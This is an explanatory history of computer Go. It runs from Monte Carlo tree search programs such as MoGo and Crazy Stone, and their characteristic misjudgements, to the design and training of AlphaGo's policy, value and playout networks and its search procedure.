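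MoGo gained a little more strength by giving new positions starting estimates instead of empty records. The best estimates came from small patterns that another program, RLGO, had learned by playing against itself. These estimates were worth about as much as 50 playouts and raised the win rate from 60% to 69%. With ten minutes per game and the better weighting formula, MoGo beat GNU Go 97% of the time.

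RAVE also made the uncertainty bonus in UCT unnecessary, at least in searches of up to tens of thousands of playouts. MoGo played best with the bonus's weight, c, set to 0, because even a move the program never selected still collected results from playouts in which it came later. Gelly and Silver thought the bonus might matter again with millions of playouts. AlphaGo's selection rule later included a different form of bonus.

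### Patterns learned from strong players

A full-size board has up to 361 legal moves, and a search tree that tries them all stays very shallow. Wang and Gelly first restricted the tree to the area around one group and its neighbours. This raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go on 13×13 from 27% to 56%, but the program could no longer compare moves across the whole board. In *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007), Coulom had a program learn from human games which moves to consider.

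He used 652 games by strong players on KGS, which contain about 132,000 moves, and treated each move as a small tournament in which the move that the human chose had beaten all the other legal ones. From these results he computed strength ratings, as chess federations do for players. He rated features of moves instead of individual moves, and multiplied the values of all the features a move had. For example, take a move with these features:

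- it rescues a group that has just come down to one liberty (11.37)
- it is on the second line from the edge (1.49)
- it is close to the last move (2.84)
- it is close to the move before that (3.08)
- it is on a point that either side might end up owning (1.41)

The product is about 209. The program divides this by the sum of the products for all legal moves to get the probability that a strong player would choose the move. In 34.9% of the positions in a separate set of games, the move it rated most probable was the one the human played.

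On its own, this made a "terribly weak" player, in Coulom's words, because it kept blundering. Crazy Stone used a fast version with only a few features to choose moves in the playouts, and the full version to decide which moves to include in the tree. After an initial period, the program considered only the highest-rated move in a position. It added the second after 40 more playouts, the third after 96, the tenth after about 2,000 and the twentieth after about 60,000. A good move with a low rating was added late, but the program never excluded it permanently.

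Coulom measured both uses in matches against GNU Go.

| Board and time per game | No patterns | In playouts only | In playouts and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9, 1.5 minutes | 38.2% | 68.2% | 90.6% |
| 19×19, 32 minutes | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 19×19, 128 minutes | – | – | 57.1% |

On the full 19×19 board, better playouts did not make Crazy Stone stronger until it also limited the number of moves in the tree. With both changes and enough time, it overtook GNU Go, a year after Coulom had doubted that a search of the whole board could work. In a forum post, Coulom put the total gain at about 600 Elo points. The method learned from human games, as AlphaGo's policy network later did.

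### Parallel search

Playouts are independent of each other, so they are fairly easy to divide among processors. In MoGo's first parallel version, all the processors worked on one tree in shared memory and took turns updating it. Using four processors raised its rating by about 100 Elo points on the Computer Go Server, where programs play each other. The parallel version was only as strong as the original when both ran the same number of playouts, so the gain came entirely from the extra playouts. Gelly and Silver report that a later version of MoGo gained about 100 Elo points on 13×13 boards with every doubling of computing power.

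Processors in separate machines can't share a tree this way, because they would spend their time exchanging updates. MoGo Titan, the version for large clusters, shared only the positions near the root, which have the most visits, and each machine grew the deeper parts by itself. It ran on 800 processors of Huygens, the Dutch national supercomputer.

### Matches with professionals

Programs first reached professional level on the 9×9 board. On the Computer Go Server, GNU Go and the rule-based version of Many Faces of Go were rated about 1,800 Elo in 2006. MoGo and Crazy Stone were rated 2,500 in 2007. By 2010, Zen, a new Japanese program, and a version of Many Faces that its developer had rebuilt around MCTS were both rated 2,700. MoGo was the first program to beat a professional on 9×9. *Fuego*, by Enzenberger, Müller and colleagues, describes an open-source program that was the first to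 beat a top professional at that size, and it did so without a handicap.

The clearest measure of progress on the full board is the ranks that programs held against people on KGS. The best rule-based programs had reached 5 kyu. MoGo held 2 kyu in 2007, the year it won all seven of its games at the Computer Olympiad. Zen was the first program to keep a dan rank, and by 2011 it was 4 dan, in the top 5% of ranked players on KGS. Gelly and Silver calculated that programs had improved by more than one rank a year since the first jump. Crazy Stone reached 5 dan in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014. Other programs, including the open-source Pachi, used the same basic method.

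Professionals still had to give these programs large handicaps, but the handicaps were shrinking. In 2008, Crazy Stone beat Kaori Aoba, a Japanese 4 dan professional, with eight stones in September and seven in December. MoGo Titan also won with seven stones, against the 9 dan professional Jun-Xun Zhou. In March 2013, Crazy Stone needed only four to beat Yoshio Ishida, a 9 dan who had held two of Japan's main titles. HandTalk had needed eleven against trainees in 1997. These were mostly single games and give only a rough idea of a program's level, but the results are consistent with the KGS ranks, which are based on many games against many opponents.

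Improvement was slowing by then. Plaat writes that programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo. On 21 March 2014, Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, another 9 dan, by 2.5 points, again receiving four stones. The game was part of the Densei-sen, an annual event in which the two finalists of the UEC Cup play a professional, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can’t Win”* (2014).

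Alan Levinovitz, who covered the event for *Wired*, asked Coulom afterwards when a program would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered, and added that he did not like to make predictions. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had given a similar forecast in 2007. AlphaGo won its first even game against a professional in October 2015, nineteen months after Coulom's answer.

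## Positions that Monte Carlo programs misjudged

Playouts estimate a position well when the two sides' random mistakes cancel out. They fail when only one side has to find a series of exact moves. Suppose White can threaten a black group in five ways, and Black has one correct answer to each threat. A competent player finds all five, so the group is certain to live. If Black's move in a playout has a 50% chance of being correct each time, the group lives in (1/2)^5, or 1 playout in 32. The program therefore estimates the group's chance of living at about 3%, however many playouts it runs.

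The tree can correct the error, but it has to grow ten moves deep, because each threat and answer it contains only doubles the estimate, to 1/16, then 1/8, and so on. White can also make the threats in 120 different orders. Better playouts help, but even if they find each answer 90% of the time, the group lives in only 59% of the playouts.

### Capturing races

In a capturing race, two neighbouring groups are cut off and neither has two eyes, so each normally must capture the other to live. In simple cases the players take turns filling liberties, and the group with more liberties wins. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) compares two such races. In one, both groups have eight liberties and White must fill one immediately. In the other, Black has eight liberties to White's six and would waste a move by playing there. No program at the time could reliably tell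 such positions apart.

Playouts don't fill the liberties in turn. If the fourteen liberties of the second race are filled in random order, the last one filled belongs to Black's group with probability 8/14, so Black wins the race in only 57% of playouts. Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues (2010), in *Current Frontiers in Computer Go*, report that playouts may give each side about a 50% chance even when one has clearly won. Tree search helps only to a limited extent, because a player can fill eight liberties in 40,320 orders and the program uses its visits to compare them, although people see at once that the order makes no difference.

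Müller (2010), in *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010*, analysed a 13×13 game that an experimental version of Fuego lost to a 6 dan amateur. Late in the game, White had 26.5 points and Black had about 18, but after three million playouts the program, playing Black, still estimated its chance of winning at 60%. White had won a capturing race in the top left but kept those points in only about 60% of playouts. In the bottom left, Black captured completely safe white stones in more than 60% of playouts. Increasing the number of playouts from 10,000 to 10 million improved the estimate for the top left but not for the bottom left.

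Müller also followed one playout move by move. A random black move threatened White's winning group in the top left. White had to answer on one particular point but played elsewhere, then twice reduced its own eye space, and the group died.

### Seki and killing shapes

In a typical seki, a black group and a white group share their last two liberties, and neither player can safely fill one. In a playout, both sides keep playing until only their own eyes are empty, so one of them eventually fills a shared liberty. Unless the playouts have a special rule for seki, they end with one group captured when both should survive.

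The experimental Fuego misjudged a seki in a 9×9 game in Barcelona against Ping-Chiang Chou, a 4 dan professional. When one of Chou's groups lived in seki, the program's estimate of its chances went up, and Müller had to resign on its behalf. He had written a fix for seki long before, but left it out because it made Fuego slightly weaker overall.

Monte Carlo programs also misjudged killing shapes, which Go players call nakade. If a surrounded group's only eye space is three empty points in a row, the defender can save the group by playing the middle point to make two eyes, unless the attacker plays there first. MoGo lost a game by playing next to the middle point, after which its opponent took that point and killed the group. According to Rimmel and colleagues, the tree search does not find such moves because the playout results hardly change until many stones are inside the eye space.

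In *Adding expert knowledge and exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Chaslot, Fiter and colleagues (2009) explain why MoGo's developers had missed this weakness. They tested the program mainly against other versions of itself, which shared the weakness, so it almost never showed until humans found it. They then added a playout rule to take the middle of any three-point hole enclosed by enemy stones. On a 9×9 board, the new version beat the old one in 52.8% of games with 10,000 playouts per move and 56.2% with 300,000. With 45 seconds per move on eight processor cores, it won 66.2%. The rule did not cover more complicated shapes.

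### Ladders

In a ladder, the attacker must fill the right one of two liberties at every step. If each choice in a playout has a one in two chance of being right, 1 playout in 4,096 follows a twelve-step ladder to the end. MoGo, Fuego and Many Faces of Go had playout rules for capturing groups with two liberties that applied only if the group could not gain a liberty by extending. In a ladder, the group gains one at each step until the end, so the rules did not apply before then.

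Monte Carlo programs wasted moves on stones that were already lost. Rimmel and colleagues describe a handicap game in which MoGo played next to two white stones already caught in a ladder. Its professional opponent used the free turn to invade an area that could have become MoGo's territory.

A ladder that fails can still decide a fight elsewhere on the board. In 2003, the Korean professional Lee Sedol, playing Black, started a ladder that even a weak player could see would not work. The moves he forced his opponent to answer ran towards the bottom right corner, where White had already won a capturing race. They reversed the result of that race, and Black captured all the white stones there. To find this plan, a program would have had to judge both the ladder and the distant race correctly.

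### Two fights at once

Errors multiply when a result depends on several fights. Suppose White needs two groups to live, and each lives in 60% of playouts. Both then live in only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so Black appears to be winning 64% of the time. In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller (2013) tested this on ten leading programs. They call a group safe if it lives with reasonable play but may easily die in playouts, and solid if it rarely dies even in playouts.

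The test used fifteen 9×9 positions in which White had two safe groups and was winning. Each position also had two versions in which one of the groups was solid, so only one fight remained. Each program searched with between 1,000 and 128,000 playouts and passed if it estimated Black's win rate at or below a threshold of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. Seven of the programs could report their win rates.

Most of the seven programs failed more than half of the positions with two safe groups, even at the threshold of 0.5. Fuego passed none of them at 0.3, even with 128,000 playouts. The programs generally did better when one group was solid, because the tree search could often resolve a single fight. Zen passed most of the positions with two safe groups, and its developers said its playouts were slow and contained a lot of Go knowledge.

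In a second test, the programs had to find a winning move in 33 positions with at least one seki.

| Program | Best result out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Zen | 33 |
| Steenvreter | 33 |
| Many Faces of Go | 32 |
| Aya | 32 |
| Crazy Stone | 30 |
| GNU Go | 29 |
| Fuego | about half |

Aya's score rose from 27 to 32 as its playouts increased from 1,000 to 128,000, but the other programs improved little. Fuego, whose playouts had no rules for seki, did much worse than the older, rule-based GNU Go.

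These results are good evidence that the knowledge in the playouts mattered more than the number of playouts, but they don't show how often such positions occur in real games. Huang and Müller chose the two-group positions to be too deep for Fuego's tree, which partly explains its poor result. Black was losing in all of them, so a program that always underestimated Black would have passed the test.

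### Search traps and the horizon effect

Averaging can also hide a short refutation. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studied this in chess. It defines a search trap as a position after a mistake from which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. In a level-5 trap the win takes five moves, counting both players' moves, so a minimax search six moves deep, which includes the mistake, always finds it. In about 12% of the positions taken from grandmaster games after 47 moves, counted the same way, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or less.

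They then ran UCT, the selection method described earlier, with as much search effort as minimax needed to find the trap. On their scale, a guaranteed loss is −1, so the move into the trap should score close to −1. These are UCT's estimates for one position at each level.

| Trap level | Move UCT rated best | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
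| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the losing move lower each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was tiny. It usually failed to recognise traps at these levels even when Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap and gave it ten times the effort. UCT spent most of its time on positions deeper than the forced win.

Ramanujan and colleagues thought shallow traps were unlikely in Go because a game rarely ends abruptly, but deeper traps did occur. In Barcelona, the 9 dan professional Chun-Hsun Chou was losing to an experimental version of Fuego when he set a trap in a capturing race. The program fell into it at move 40. At move 46, after ten million playouts, it still estimated its chance of winning at 67%, because it expected a line of play in which it would get the key point. Chou took that point at move 51, and the estimate fell to 45%.

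A related problem is the horizon effect, which also occurs in chess programs that search to a fixed depth. Such a program may play pointless threats because they push an unavoidable loss beyond that depth. Monte Carlo programs have no fixed depth, but the moves in their trees are much better than those in their playouts. For example, the tree may show that a group will die in ten moves. If the program first makes two threats elsewhere and the opponent answers both, the group will die in fourteen moves instead. If the tree does not reach that far, the group again survives in some playouts, so the threats seem to improve the program's position.

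These threats can be valuable later, because a player who has lost a stone in a ko needs a threat elsewhere before recapturing. Couëtoux and colleagues show a position in which White can save a group late in the game with one such threat, but most Monte Carlo programs would have used it up much earlier. Averaging encourages programs to play these threats early, because the visits in which the opponent ignored a threat with only one good reply still raise its average value.

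### Far ahead or far behind

Counting only wins and losses helped programs protect a small lead, but they played sloppy moves when they were very far ahead. Baudiš (2011), the developer of Pachi, attributes this to the low signal-to-noise ratio in such positions.

Suppose playout margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the program runs 10,000 playouts for each move. In an even position, a move that gains one extra point raises the win rate by 2 percentage points, four times the standard error of 0.5. When the program leads by 60 points, the same gain raises the win rate by only 0.02 percentage points, about half the standard error of 0.04. The program can no longer distinguish the better move from the worse one and may give away points until the game is close.

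A program that is far behind has the same difficulty. It wins only the playouts in which the opponent blunders, so it tends to choose moves that give the opponent a chance to blunder, such as a threat that any human would answer. These moves often make its position worse. AlphaGo also played such moves after move 78 of the game it lost to Lee Sedol in 2016.

Handicap games made the problem worse, because the program started with a large lead against a stronger player. Baudiš tried to correct this with dynamic komi, which adds points to or subtracts them from each playout's score before the program records who won. If the program is 60 points ahead, subtracting 55 makes the playouts close again, so that single points matter. His thesis, *MCTS with Information Sharing* (2011), reports that this made Pachi stronger. Dynamic komi could not help a program that was wrong about which groups were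 alive, because it adjusted scores from the same playouts that produced the error.

### Attempts at a general solution

More computing power had diminishing returns. On the full board, MoGo with 2,000 playouts per move won 90.5% of games against a version with 1,000, but with 512,000 it won only 58.5% against a version with 256,000. Couëtoux and colleagues attribute this partly to the kinds of positions described in this section.

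Developers therefore kept adding rules to the playouts. In some capturing races, for example, a player has to connect their stones before filling a liberty, or the opponent can capture them first. Chaslot and colleagues made MoGo's playouts replace half of the moves that filled a liberty too early with a connecting move, where possible. The new version won 52.7% of 9×9 games and 54.7% of 19×19 games against the old one, but still misjudged harder races. Each rule also slowed the playouts and could upset the balance between Black and White. Rimmel and colleagues found that a rule could help one program but not another.

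Coulom proposed a more general way to find important fights, called criticality. A point's criticality is how much more often its final owner wins the playout than chance would predict. If Black and White each win half the playouts and each own the point in half of them, the owner should win 50% by chance. If the owner wins 80%, the criticality is 0.3. Criticality can draw the search towards a capturing race, but it does not show who is winning the race. Baudiš reported gains in Pachi, but criticality helped MoGo very little and Zen not at all.

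Other researchers adapted playouts during the game by having them repeat replies that had recently led to a win. This worked in simple programs, but nobody published a similar success with a strong program. Separate local searches solved endgame puzzles and isolated life-and-death problems, but by 2013 no one had successfully combined them with a full-board Monte Carlo program.

Another approach was to replace averaging with minimax. Ramanujan and Selman tried this in mancala, a board game in which players capture stones from rows of pits (*Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, 2011). Their program replaced playouts with an evaluation function and passed the results up the tree by minimax. It beat ordinary UCT and alpha-beta search. The difference in captured stones was a good enough evaluation for mancala, but Go programs had no comparable evaluation function until AlphaGo's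 value network.

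## AlphaGo's policy and value networks

By 2013, the best programs that learned from human games predicted about 41% of strong amateurs' moves, up from 35% for Coulom's pattern ratings in 2007. They still played badly without search. In December 2014, two research groups independently showed that convolutional networks with many layers predicted more moves and also played reasonably well on their own. AlphaGo's networks grew out of this work.

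### Predicting expert moves

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained one eight-layer network on 81,000 professional games and another on 86,000 games by strong players on KGS. The input consisted of both sides' stones, the number of liberties of each group, and any point that the ko rule made illegal. On games outside the training data, the networks predicted 41.1% of the professionals' moves and 44.4% of the KGS players' moves. The networks then played complete games without looking ahead, winning 86% to 87% against GNU Go under Chinese rules and 12% to 14% against Fuego, which had ten seconds per move. These results suggested a rank of 4 or 5 kyu.

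Clark and Storkey deliberately left the previous moves out of the input. Strong players often answer close to the opponent's last stone, so a network can predict many moves just by favouring that area. Without the previous moves, the prediction accuracy of Sutskever and Nair's two-layer network from 2008 dropped from 34.6% to 21.8%. Clark and Storkey expected relying on the last move to hurt in actual games, where that move may have been a bad one.

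Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, included the previous moves and used a larger network. It predicted 55.2% of the moves in KGS games. Huang, a 6 dan amateur, tried the same task on a sample of positions and got 52% right, plus or minus 6 points. The group also compared networks of different sizes. A filter is a set of weights that a layer applies at every point of the board, so a layer with more filters can detect more kinds of shape.

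| Layers | Filters per layer | Moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Without any search, the largest network won 47% of its games against Pachi when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts per move, and 11% when Pachi ran 100,000. The network ranked the expert's move among its ten most probable moves 94% of the time, so a search using the network could ignore most legal moves.

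*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes Darkforest, a Facebook program whose networks were trained to predict the next three moves instead of one. The networks had 12 layers of up to 384 filters and predicted about 57% of moves, only 2 percentage points more than the 2014 network. But the strongest version won 94% of games against Pachi when Pachi used 10,000 playouts, and 73% when it used 100,000. It held a rank of 3 dan on KGS without search. Part of the improvement came from training on professional games and from better training settings.

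Darkforest judged the whole board well but sometimes failed to make two eyes or lost a capturing race. Occasionally it lost a ladder, probably because strong players rarely play ladders out and the training games contained few examples. Tian and Zhu added a small separate search to handle ladders. These failures hardly affect the prediction rate, which counts every move equally, but one wrong move in a fight can lose a large group.

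### The supervised policy network

All four people who wrote the 2014 paper from Google and Toronto later worked on AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues describe the version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. They first trained a policy network on human games, much as in 2014.

The policy network has 13 layers and about 3.9 million weights. Its input is 48 planes, which are 19×19 grids of numbers describing the stones and some facts about them. The first layer applies 192 filters to five-by-five patches, and each of the next eleven applies 192 filters to three-by-three patches. The last layer combines the results at each point into a score for a move there. The first layer carries information two points in each direction and the next eleven carry it one point each, so a move's score depends only on the planes' values within 13 lines of it. A stone farther away can affect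 the score only if it changes some of those values.

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. If three moves have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The training data were 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players of 6 to 9 dan. Silver and colleagues set aside the first million positions for testing. They trained on the rest in all eight rotations and reflections, since turning or flipping the board does not change which move is best. Clark and Storkey had instead forced the filters to be symmetrical, but Maddison and colleagues found that this helped only in small networks.

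The weights change according to

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

where σ stands for the weights, s is the position, a is the move the human played, and p(a|s) is the probability that the network gave it. Each update shifts the weights in the direction that increases this probability fastest. Suppose the human chose the second of the three moves above. The formula raises its score in proportion to 1 − 0.24, the amount by which its probability fell short, and lowers the other two in proportion to their own probabilities. If the program could adjust the scores directly, a step of 0.1 would raise the probability of the human's move from 24% to 27%. Training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

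The paper's 57.0% accuracy figure is for a larger network than the one AlphaGo used in matches, which scored 55.4%. The larger network had 256 filters per layer and averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board. When both networks played without search, the larger one won 69% of the games. However, it took more than eleven times as long to evaluate a position, and when both sides used search, AlphaGo with the larger network won only 5% of games against the match version.

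Even without search, the match network was much stronger than its 2014 predecessor, although it was hardly more accurate. It won 55% of its games against Pachi, which ran 400,000 playouts per move in this test, and 8% against Crazy Stone, which was far stronger than Pachi.

### The playout policy

The policy network takes about 3 milliseconds to choose a move. At that speed, a 300-move playout would take almost a second, and a search needs thousands of playouts. Silver and colleagues trained a much simpler policy for playouts, using 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. The simpler policy chooses a move in 2 microseconds and finishes the same playout in 0.6 milliseconds, but it predicted only 24.2% of human moves.

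Unlike the other three, the playout policy is not a deep network. It adds up a weight for every feature that a move has, then applies softmax to the totals. Because e is raised to the power of a sum, this amounts to multiplying one factor per feature, as Coulom's program did. According to Silver and colleagues, the features include:

- 69,338 three-by-three patterns of stones and liberties around the move
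- 32,207 diamond-shaped patterns of twelve points near the opponent's last move
- 8,192 patterns for killing shapes
- whether the move saves stones from capture
- whether it is next to the previous move

AlphaGo's playout policy contained less hand-written knowledge than the best earlier programs' policies. Its accuracy at predicting moves is a poor guide to its usefulness in a search. Tian and Zhu built a similar policy that predicted 25.1% of moves in professional games, but their program, Darkforest, played worse with it than with Pachi's hand-written playout rules.

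### Learning to win instead of to imitate

A network trained to imitate people also learns their mistakes, and its training rewards predicting an obvious reply as much as finding the move that decides the game. Silver and colleagues then copied the supervised policy network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning to win games.

1. The current network plays 128 games against an earlier version of itself, drawn at random from a pool. It picks moves at random according to its probabilities, so the games differ.
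2. The program scores each finished game, with z = +1 if the current network won and z = −1 if it lost.
3. It goes back through the current network's moves and changes the weights ρ according to Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ.
4. After every 500 rounds, it adds a copy of the current network to the pool.

The formula is the same as in supervised learning, except that a is now the network's own move and z sets the direction of the update. All the network's moves in a game become more probable if it won and less probable if it lost. This rewards bad moves in won games, but over many games the errors cancel out. Suppose the network plays A and B equally often in some position, and wins 60% of the games after A and 40% after B. In 100 games, A gets 30 increases and 20 decreases, while B gets 20 increases and 30 decreases, so the network gradually shifts towards A.

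The network trains against a pool of its earlier versions because, if it played only its latest version, it could learn tricks that fail against other opponents.

Silver and colleagues ran the whole training process twice. The second time, they replaced the game's result, z, with z − v, where v is the value network's prediction for the position. If v is 0.8, a win counts as only +0.2 and a loss as −1.8. A win that was already likely is weak evidence that the moves were good, so subtracting v makes the updates less noisy. The change improved play slightly.

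The network played 1.28 million games in one day on 50 GPUs, and then beat the supervised network in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of games against Pachi running 100,000 playouts per move. Silver and colleagues compare this with the 2014 network's 11%, but part of that gain came from better supervised training, since the supervised network had already won 55% against Pachi at a higher setting.

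In *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) followed nearly the same procedure at a university in Taiwan and got results almost as good as DeepMind's. Their supervised network predicted 56% of moves in KGS games, and their reinforcement-learning network won 70% of its games against Pachi after a single training run without the v correction.

The reinforcement learning network was the stronger player, but it was worse than the supervised network at suggesting moves for AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates the probability on one. AlphaGo's search therefore used the supervised network, and the reinforcement learning network only produced training games for the value network.

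### Predicting the winner

For a position s, the value network estimates the average result z if the reinforcement-learning network played both sides from there. The estimate ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a value of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning.

Its design is almost the same as the policy network's. It has one extra input plane for the colour of the player to move. The other planes distinguish only between the player's own stones and the opponent's, but the network has to know who receives the komi. Near the end, a layer of 256 units combines information from the whole board, and a final unit turns it into a single number. During training, the weights θ change according to

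Δθ ∝ (z − v(s)) · ∂v(s) / ∂θ

If Black won and the network estimated 0.2 for Black, the difference is 0.8 and training raises the estimate. If the estimate was already 0.9, training raises it by much less. These changes reduce the mean squared error, the average of (z − v)², where z is the game's result (1 for a Black win) and v is the network's estimate.

Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on all positions from the human games on KGS, each labelled with the game's final result. The error was low on the training positions but almost twice as high on new ones, because the network had memorised the games. This is called overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training data that do not apply elsewhere.

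The problem for the value network was that every position in a game has the same label, the game's result. The 29.4 million KGS positions therefore come with only 160,000 results, one per game. A 200-move game provides 200 positions, each differing from the one before by a single stone or a capture. Suppose Black is ahead until move 180 and then loses a large group by mistake. Black's good positions before the mistake are all labelled as losses. If there were only one such position, memorising its result would not reduce the network's error much, and similar positions from better games would outweigh it. But 180 positions share the same early stones in the corners, so the network can reduce its error by recognising the game and memorising its result. The policy network had less of this problem because each position has its own label, the next move. It predicted 58.0% of the moves in the training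 data and 55.4% in the test data.

To fix this, Silver and colleagues generated more than 30 million new games and took just one position from each. As *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out, they could have got 30 million positions from only 150,000 games of 200 moves, but that would have led to overfitting again. They generated each game in three parts.

1. The program picks a random number U between 1 and 450. The supervised network plays the first U − 1 moves for both sides.
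2. Move U is a completely random legal move.
3. The reinforcement-learning network plays both sides until the end of the game. The program saves only the position right after the random move, along with the result.

If U is 121, for instance, the supervised network plays 120 moves, the program plays move 121 at random, and the resulting position goes into the training data. The supervised and random moves make the positions more varied. They do not distort the labels, because the reinforcement-learning network plays every move after the saved position.

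These are the errors for both kinds of training data.

| Training data | Error on training data | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| All positions from human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The new network fitted the training data less closely, but it did nearly as well on new positions as on its training positions. The gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. This is better evidence of reduced overfitting than the drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234, since human games and self-play games may not be equally easy to predict. The experiment changed both the number of games and the players, so it does not show how much each change contributed, though 30 million separate results are much harder to memorise than 160,000.

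Silver and colleagues also compared the value network with the average result of 100 playouts from each of a set of positions from human expert games. The value network was more accurate than the fast playout policy at every stage of the game. It was nearly as accurate as playouts by the reinforcement-learning network and used 15,000 times less computation. That saving is about what one would expect, because 100 playouts of 150 moves require 15,000 network evaluations.

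The value network therefore avoids one of the main problems of Monte Carlo programs. A group that needs five correct answers to live usually dies in random playouts, but it usually lives in the training games if the reinforcement-learning network plays them. The value network still estimates how the reinforcement-learning network would do against itself, not the result of perfect play. If both sides in the training games misplay a certain kind of fight in the same way, the labels are wrong and the value network learns the mistake.

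Another limitation was that all the training games used a komi of 7.5. If Black leads by 7 points before komi, Black loses with a komi of 7.5 but wins with 6.5, the usual value in Japan. Such close games are rare, but Wu and colleagues cite one that DeepZenGo, the neural-network successor to Zen, lost to the professional Mi Yuting. Their value network gives 41 estimates at once, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5, and also predicts who will own each point. With this network, their program won 67.6% of games against the same program with an ordinary value network. The separate estimates also let the program adjust the komi during a game, as Baudiš had done with playouts. In two-stone handicap games, this raised its win rate against a fixed opponent from 50.0% to 57.2%.

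### Go knowledge supplied by hand

AlphaGo's policy and value networks learned from examples, but the 48 input planes they received described more than the stones on the board.

| Information about each point | Planes |
|---|---|
| Own stone, opponent's stone or empty | 3 |
| How many turns ago a player moved there | 8 |
| Liberties of the group there | 8 |
| Liberties after a move there | 8 |
| Number of enemy stones a move there would capture | 8 |
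| Number of own stones a move there would expose to capture | 8 |
| Whether a move there captures a group in a ladder | 1 |
| Whether a move there escapes from a ladder | 1 |
| Whether a move there is legal and does not fill the player's own eye | 1 |
| Constants (all ones and all zeros) | 2 |

Several planes encode each number. For liberties, the first plane marks groups with one liberty, the second marks groups with two, and so on up to the eighth, which marks groups with eight or more.

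Most of the information in the input planes follows directly from the rules, and a large enough network could compute it from the stones, though counting the liberties of a long group takes many layers. The ladder planes required more Go-specific programming. The program fills them in by running a small search that follows each ladder to its end, much like the local searches in rule-based programs. The policy network then receives the result next to the threatened stones, even if it depends on a stone more than 13 lines away.

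Silver and colleagues tested how much the input planes helped by training networks of the same size on fewer planes. Each network then played, without search, against the one trained on all the planes.

| Input | Moves predicted | Games won against the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Stones and a constant (4 planes) | 47.6% | 25% |
| Also the turns since each move (12 planes) | 54.7% | 30% |
| Also the liberties (20 planes) | 54.7% | 38% |
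| All 48 planes | 55.4% | 50% |

The record of recent moves increased accuracy by 7.1 percentage points but the win rate by only 5. Liberties did not improve accuracy, but they added 8 points to the win rate. The remaining planes, including those for ladders, added 0.7 points of accuracy and 12 points to the win rate. Clark and Storkey were therefore right that previous moves help a network predict people's moves much more than they help it beat an opponent.

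No input plane indicated which groups were alive or connected, or who controlled an area. AlphaGo's networks had to learn these judgements from games, whereas programmers had spent decades writing rules for them.

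## AlphaGo's search and its results against earlier programs

AlphaGo chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, as Crazy Stone and MoGo did. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), the new idea was to add learned networks to this search. The policy network directs the search towards promising moves, while the value network and playouts together evaluate the positions it reaches.

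### One simulation from root to backup

For each move in the tree, AlphaGo stores the probability P from the policy network, the number of visits n, and the average result Q. Like the value network's estimates, results range from −1 to +1, here from the point of view of the player making the move. One pass through the tree, which Silver and colleagues call a simulation, has four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, AlphaGo repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n), where N is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant. It stops at the first position that is not in the tree yet, the leaf.
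2. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates the leaf's value, v. The fast playout policy also plays one game from the leaf to the end, with result z. The leaf's combined value is (1 − λ) · v + λ · z. AlphaGo used λ = 0.5, which gives both halves equal weight.
3. **Backup.** AlphaGo goes back along the path, adds a visit to every move and includes the leaf's value in each average, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.
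4. **Expansion.** After about 40 visits to the same leaf, AlphaGo adds it to the tree, and the policy network calculates P for every legal move there.

Suppose Black's move A has 60 visits and an average value, Q, of 0.20. The next simulation goes through A to a leaf where the value network gives Black 0.3, but Black loses the playout. The leaf's value is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35, and A's average falls to 0.19. If Black had won the playout, the leaf's value would have been 0.65 and A's average would have risen to 0.21.

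The real program averages v and z separately and then combines the two averages, because the value network evaluates each leaf only once, whereas every visit produces a new playout.

AlphaGo's playouts also reuse moves from the search tree. During each simulation, the program stores the most probable move in each position it passes through in the tree, along with the stones immediately around that move and the previous one. When the same local arrangement comes up in a playout, the program usually plays the stored move. Once the search has found the only correct answer to a threat, later playouts are therefore more likely to play it. Silver and colleagues did not measure how much this helped.

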